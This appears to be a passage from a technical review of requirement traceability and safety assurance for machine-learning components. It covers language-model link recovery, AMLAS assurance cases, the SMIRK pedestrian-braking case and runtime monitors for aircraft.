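Some learned models, such as those in digital twins, need updating far more often. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular object, such as one aircraft's brakes. It receives data from the object and helps people or software decide what to do with the object. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, distinguish a digital twin from a digital model, where people transfer the data by hand, and a digital shadow, where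 data flow automatically but only from the object to the computer. They cite a review in which fewer than 10% of digital-twin studies demonstrated data flowing back to the object.

Because a full simulation is often too slow for decisions during operation, a twin may use a surrogate instead. The surrogate then has to stay consistent with both the simulation and the real object:

|surrogate − object| ≤ |surrogate − simulation| + |simulation − object|

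Suppose the simulation predicts that an aircraft's brakes will reach 400 °C after landing, and the surrogate predicts 405 °C. But the brakes have worn, and a sensor measures 430 °C. The surrogate closely matches a simulation that no longer describes these brakes. If the crew may take off again only below 420 °C, the surrogate's 25-degree error leads to the wrong decision, while the same error at 300 °C would make no difference. Chen and colleagues criticise the usual practice of judging surrogates by their accuracy on stored data rather than by the decisions they lead to.

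The team could retrain the surrogate directly on the sensor readings. It would then fit the brakes better in the conditions measured so far, but it would no longer match the simulation, and any guarantee derived from the simulation would no longer apply. The team could instead add the wear to the simulation, check it against the sensor readings, and retrain the surrogate from the corrected simulation. This takes longer but keeps the surrogate consistent with the simulation and the simulation consistent with the brakes.

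When a digital twin updates itself every hour, its trace links become suspect every hour, too often for people to review them. Engineers would have to set limits in advance on how much the surrogate can differ from the simulation and the simulation from the sensor data, and have software stop using the twin when either difference exceeds its limit. In aviation, EASA does not currently accept models that keep learning in service, which rules out surrogates that retrain themselves in flight.

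### Language models that create or repair links

Language models can search for missing or outdated links much faster than people can, but with many errors. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of using GPT-5 to find the code files that implement each requirement in three projects. The first gave the model only the 20 files most similar to the requirement. The second gave it all the code and told it to include false links rather than miss real ones. In the third, two copies of the model argued for and against each link, and another copy decided.

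The table gives the average results, with the counts for the aerospace project, which has 393 true links.

| Approach | Average share of true links found | Average share of proposed links that were true | Aerospace: true links found | Aerospace: false links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most similar files | 42.3% | 43.6% | 95 | 111 |
| All the code | 80.9% | 17.8% | 274 | 1,225 |
| Debate | 71.0% | 24.5% | 198 | 554 |

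With the second approach, a reviewer of the aerospace project would have to check 1,499 proposed links, only a seventh of all possible pairs. The proposed links would omit 119 true ones. A missing link does more harm than a false one, which a reviewer can reject, because nobody will know to check the code when the requirement changes. The tests used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, and newer models may well do better.

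Language models can also invent links. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) found some links to code that was not in the material supplied. Software can easily catch this error by checking that both ends of a link exist. *SoK* (2026), a survey of traceability research, similarly suggests using fixed rules to constrain what language models produce.

Checking existing links in a narrow field is much easier. Niu and colleagues worked with requirements for the fault codes that a car stores when, for example, an expected message doesn't arrive. They gave the language model similar pairs of requirements that people had already marked as valid or invalid. It judged 98.87% of 2,132 pairs correctly, making about 24 errors. It also proposed 502 missing links, of which 85.5% were right and about 73 were wrong. All the high-level requirements followed one of four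 patterns, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would handle requirements for a lane detector.

Language models might also help link a manufacturer's system models to those of its suppliers. In *LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Li, Husung and Wang (2025) had a language model propose links between two companies' SysML models. The links were stored separately so that neither SysML model changed, and an engineer had to confirm every stage. They tried the method on one small example and gave no error rates.

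The first step in tracing a change is identifying which change an engineer is asking about. Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIC*, tested this step on invented revisions of aircraft wiring that each contained several changes. A simple text search found the right change every time the request included a distinctive name or number, but found nothing when the request only paraphrased the change. On the paraphrased requests, three small language models scored between 0.50 and 0.64 on F1, which combines missed and false selections and has a maximum of 1.

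The benchmark also included 24 requests that the software should have refused to answer because they were unclear or contradictory. Shoaib and colleagues tried a rule that rejected a model's answer unless the request literally mentioned a detail of a selected change. This reduced the unsafe reports to four of the 24, but it also lowered the share of valid requests that the models answered by 16 to 27 percentage points. All four remaining failures were among the six contradictory requests. Such a request may pass the rule because it names a real part, and the software then produces a tidy impact report for a change that nobody clearly requested.

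## Assurance arguments: justifying the links

When a link becomes suspect, a reviewer has to decide whether it is still valid. The link alone is not enough to decide this, because it records only that someone connected the two artefacts. Suppose a requirement that a pedestrian detector find 95% of pedestrians is linked to a test report in which it found 4,800 of 5,000. If the manufacturer then changes the camera, the reviewer needs to know why the report supported the requirement and which of those reasons depended on the old camera.

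In an assurance case, engineers write down why the links are justified. The best-known kind is the safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

### The parts of an assurance case

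An invented case for the pedestrian detector might contain these parts:

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that needs support | The detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| Context | Where the claim applies | City streets by day; version 12 of the weights |
| Strategy | How smaller claims support the larger one | Argue from a test on a sample of street images |
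| Smaller claims | What must be true for the strategy to work | The score is high enough; the images are a fair sample; the network has not seen them before |
| Evidence | The documents behind the smaller claims | Test report; record of when and where testers took the pictures; training record |
| Assumption | Something the engineers accept without proof | Production cars have the same camera as the test car |

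The test report supports the claim about the score. With 4,800 successes in 5,000 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above about 95.5%. But if they took every picture in one week of June, the images are not a fair sample of the year, and the claim about the sample fails even though the trace link to the report is still in place. The reviewer can also see from the recorded assumption why a new camera matters.

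Engineers often draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows. GSN also has a symbol for a justification, where the argument's author explains why a strategy is adequate (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, has six stages. Each stage has its own activities, documents and argument pattern, a template that engineers complete for their project. The method mainly covers supervised learning that ends before deployment.

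| Stage | What it produces | Gap the argument should fill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component; an argument that sets the scope of its safety case | From hazards in the vehicle to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Performance and robustness requirements for the model; results of validating them | From the component to quantities that testers can measure on a model |
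| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification sets | From the model's requirements to examples |
| 4. Learning | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | From examples to weights |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results, and proofs where possible | From weights back to the model's requirements |
| 6. Deployment | Log of assumptions; check of the target computer; integration tests; plans for monitoring | From the tested model to the vehicle in service |

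Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a car that must stop at stop signs. In the scoping stage, engineers consider how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, how many signs a car passes in that distance, and how many video frames show each sign. They conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a false one in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

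The argument for this stage assumes that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements. AMLAS does not check this, so Hawkins and colleagues say that engineers should also follow standards for the whole system. They list one of these as "UL4000", apparently meaning UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, which requires a safety case for the entire product.

In the second stage, the example combines the three requirements into a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for the detector. This score reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are false, and how well its boxes fit. Paterson and colleagues require a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. Such a justification would fail for 0.90, because a detector could reach that score by finding only 90% of the signs and never reporting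 a false one.

The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The ranges give 1,728 combinations, and the data must include samples of every viable one. Other data requirements cover relevance, accuracy and balance. The images in the example come from Germany, so the team has to remove images of signs that aren't used on British roads. The team also has too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so it merges these signs into one class to balance the set. This does no harm because the detector only has to find stop signs.

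The argument about learning is the least direct. The team records why it chose a particular type of network, why it started from weights trained for an autonomous truck, and how it balanced missed signs against false detections. These reasons can show that the development was sensible, but they don't explain what any weight does. The case therefore relies heavily on verification by people outside the development team, using data that was not used in development.

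Verification images should include many difficult scenes, such as an obstructed sign in fog and low light. Paterson and colleagues say that this set need not be complete or balanced, unlike the development data. Verifying a requirement stated as a failure rate on the road therefore needs a separate random sample.

The deployment guidance has changed most since 2021. The earlier version called for tests in operational scenarios and a log of the model's likely errors, with a safe response to each. The journal version adds a log of assumptions about the hardware, software, sensors and expected inputs. Engineers check these assumptions on the real platform and keep monitoring them in service. In the stop-sign example, the car's software stores the weights at lower precision than the development software did, so the team repeats the verification on the car's computer.

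Monitoring can also lead engineers to revise the hazard analysis. Users of a deployed decision-support system for prostate cancer found a hazard that its designers had not listed, in which the software classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue. In AMLAS, engineers return to the first stage after such a discovery.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, justify data criteria from a safety perspective, or monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

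### A complete case: the SMIRK braking system

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a full AMLAS case for a learned component, along with its code and data. SMIRK is a system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency. It exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Its ODD is a single-lane country road on a clear day, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

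Radar first finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training images. It compresses and reconstructs the picture, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unfamiliar. A few conventional rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes.

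The simulator offered eight human figures and five simple shapes. Borg and colleagues trained the system on three of the figures (two men and a woman in casual or business clothes) and a cylinder. They kept a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for verification. Engineers from another company led the verification, and the results below come from its images.

| Measure | Requirement | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
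|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian network alone fails the requirement on false detections. Adding the anomaly detector cuts these from 330 to 23 but raises the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. About half of the 330 were children whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been right. The trade-off is still defensible, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses but can almost never counteract unnecessary braking.

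The last row contradicts Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets every requirement. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of runs, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. Under the 1% limit, the pedestrian network passes but the complete component fails.

The miss rate for the construction worker is also too high, which the averages don't show. He accounts for 92% of the additional misses, presumably because he looks unlike anyone in the training images. Subtracting the misses of the woman and the child leaves at least 2,591 misses of him within 50 m, out of about 30,700 images. That is at least 8.4%, above the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker.

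In system tests, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape. The 25 scenarios cover every pair of test conditions, but even if they were a random sample, braking in all 25 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

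Borg and colleagues report several weaknesses in their own work. The simulator contains only scripted objects, so the network's training examples of non-pedestrians were little more than empty roads and cylinders. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that SMIRK ignores it within 10 m. Companies in the project were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the published record largely omits who contributed what.

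The case includes a matrix that traces requirements for the component to requirements for its data. The general requirement to identify pedestrians is linked to 18 of the 19 data requirements in the matrix, so those links are of very little use to a reviewer. The matrix omits the requirement for images without pedestrians, although those images proved to be a main weakness of the data.

### Objections to assurance cases

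The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they have an incentive to choose favourable evidence. One remedy is to record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that its literature search often found partial published cases that did not mention defeaters, and that it ended with six safety arguments from ten papers.

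*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for each doubt, with fields for the affected claim, the reason the doubt matters, the people who reviewed it, the conditions in which it arises, the response, and the remaining risk. A card for SMIRK might list the claim that the component recognises pedestrians whatever their appearance, and give the construction worker as the reason for doubt. The team would then have to answer the doubt or openly accept the risk. Having a form doesn't ensure that a team will look for doubts, so someone outside the project should be able to add them.

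Another objection is that the verdict depends on the assessor. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes writing an assurance case as a subjective task and points out that authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as they do. Reviewers may have to search project documents to reconstruct the argument before they can judge it. Numerical criteria reduce the room for disagreement, because assessors who reasonably differ over whether simulated roads resemble real ones would still agree that 2.3% does not meet a criterion of below 1%.

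There is little evidence on how often reviewers miss such errors. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters, or proposed doubts, from two industrial cases. One case covers adaptive cruise control (317 elements) and the other covers the machine that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider (506 elements). Reviewers scored each part of a defeater 0 if it was absent or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. These scores measure the quality of the defeaters, not how many real flaws the reviewers overlooked. Researchers could measure missed flaws by planting known errors in a case and counting how many each reviewer finds, as VNVSPEC's developers did with badly worded requirements.

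Confidence in a whole case is even harder to measure, because nobody knows the probability that each artefact is sound, one mistaken assumption can affect many artefacts, and some errors hardly matter. AMLAS prescribes 34 artefacts for a case like SMIRK's. In a simplified calculation where each is sound with a probability of 99% and errors are independent, the probability that all are sound is only 71%. Paterson and colleagues suggest separate arguments for confidence in the contextual documents, although they leave these out of their patterns for clarity. A team can give statistical confidence for a test result, but it has to give reasons for a claim such as "the hazard list is complete".

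### Asking less of the learned component

Engineers can shorten the argument by assigning the safety requirement to a conventional component. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy from components without machine learning may reduce the assurance burden on the learned component. Runtime assurance can provide this redundancy through a monitor that observes the system in operation and switches to a simpler backup when the system approaches a limit.

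ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021) is a standard practice for bounding complex aircraft functions in this way. Brat and Pai have written recommendations on monitors and backups to inform the FAA. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an FAA-sponsored report published in June, assesses strategies including runtime assurance and contingency management. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. The project behind the report ended in September 2024.

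Suppose a network chooses an aircraft's speed to save fuel, and the aircraft must not exceed 340 knots. A conventional monitor reads the airspeed and can hand control to the ordinary autopilot. If the aircraft can gain 2 knots per second and the autopilot needs 3 seconds to stop the increase, the monitor has to hand over control at 334 knots. Engineers can trace that threshold to a requirement and to a line of code, as they did for the speed warning.

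The network's own requirement then becomes much easier to test. If the aircraft may exceed the limit once in 10 million hours, and the monitor or backup fails one in every 10,000 times they are needed, the network may fail in a way that requires them once in 1,000 hours. Testers would need about 3,000 hours without such a failure to support that rate with 95% confidence, instead of 30 million. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so it would be invalid if a faulty airspeed sensor gave wrong readings to both the network and the monitor.

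This arrangement works because a sensor measures the hazard directly and the autopilot can recover from any state in which it takes over. Pedestrian detection usually does not meet the first condition. A monitor can identify a missed pedestrian only if it can detect the pedestrian that the network missed.

A conventional program could brake for everything SMIRK's radar detects on a collision course, but it would brake for traffic cones as well as pedestrians. SMIRK has a camera network to avoid this unnecessary braking. Engineers could meet the whole requirement with radar and an emergency stop on a warehouse robot moving at walking pace, where unnecessary stops do little harm, but not on a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h.

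An independent source can sometimes provide part of the answer. A car could compare detected stop signs with a map, which would reveal a missed permanent sign but not a missed temporary one. A light sensor can confirm that there is enough light for the detector, and in an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the car returns control to the driver when there isn't. Such a sensor detects when the car has left its operational design domain, but not when the network makes a mistake inside it. Drivers are also an imperfect fallback, because people tend to trust automation too much.

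Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examine a more demanding case in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report written for the FAA that is not FAA policy. Their hypothetical aircraft has cameras on its nose and wings. After touchdown, networks estimate its heading and its distance from the runway's centre line, and a flight management system and autopilot steer it. The report assigns the system to Level A for research purposes.

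Paul and colleagues base their argument on three "Overarching Properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way of approving software that existing standards don't suit. Intent means the specified behaviour is what people need, correctness means the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The mute branch in the speed warning would have violated innocuity. Nobody can separate the extra behaviour from the rest in a network, which is a reason to restrict what the network's outputs can do. So they include a requirement on the flight management system, downstream of the networks.

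A position monitor could limit some errors in such a system. If satellite navigation were accurate to 5 m, it could reveal that the aircraft was 15 m off the centre line, but not that it was 3 m off. Comparing the cameras would expose a dirty lens, but if all the networks were trained on the same images, they might all identify the same wrong line.

AVSI asked whether simple monitors can work for every application of machine learning, and under what conditions they cannot. SMIRK's anomaly detector is a monitor that has to be trained, because no conventional sensor measures whether an object is unfamiliar. Its weights are as hard to trace as those of the network it checks. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so a single mistake about a construction worker can prevent braking altogether. Such a monitor needs its own requirements,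 training data and tests, and an argument that its mistakes do less harm than the mistakes it prevents.
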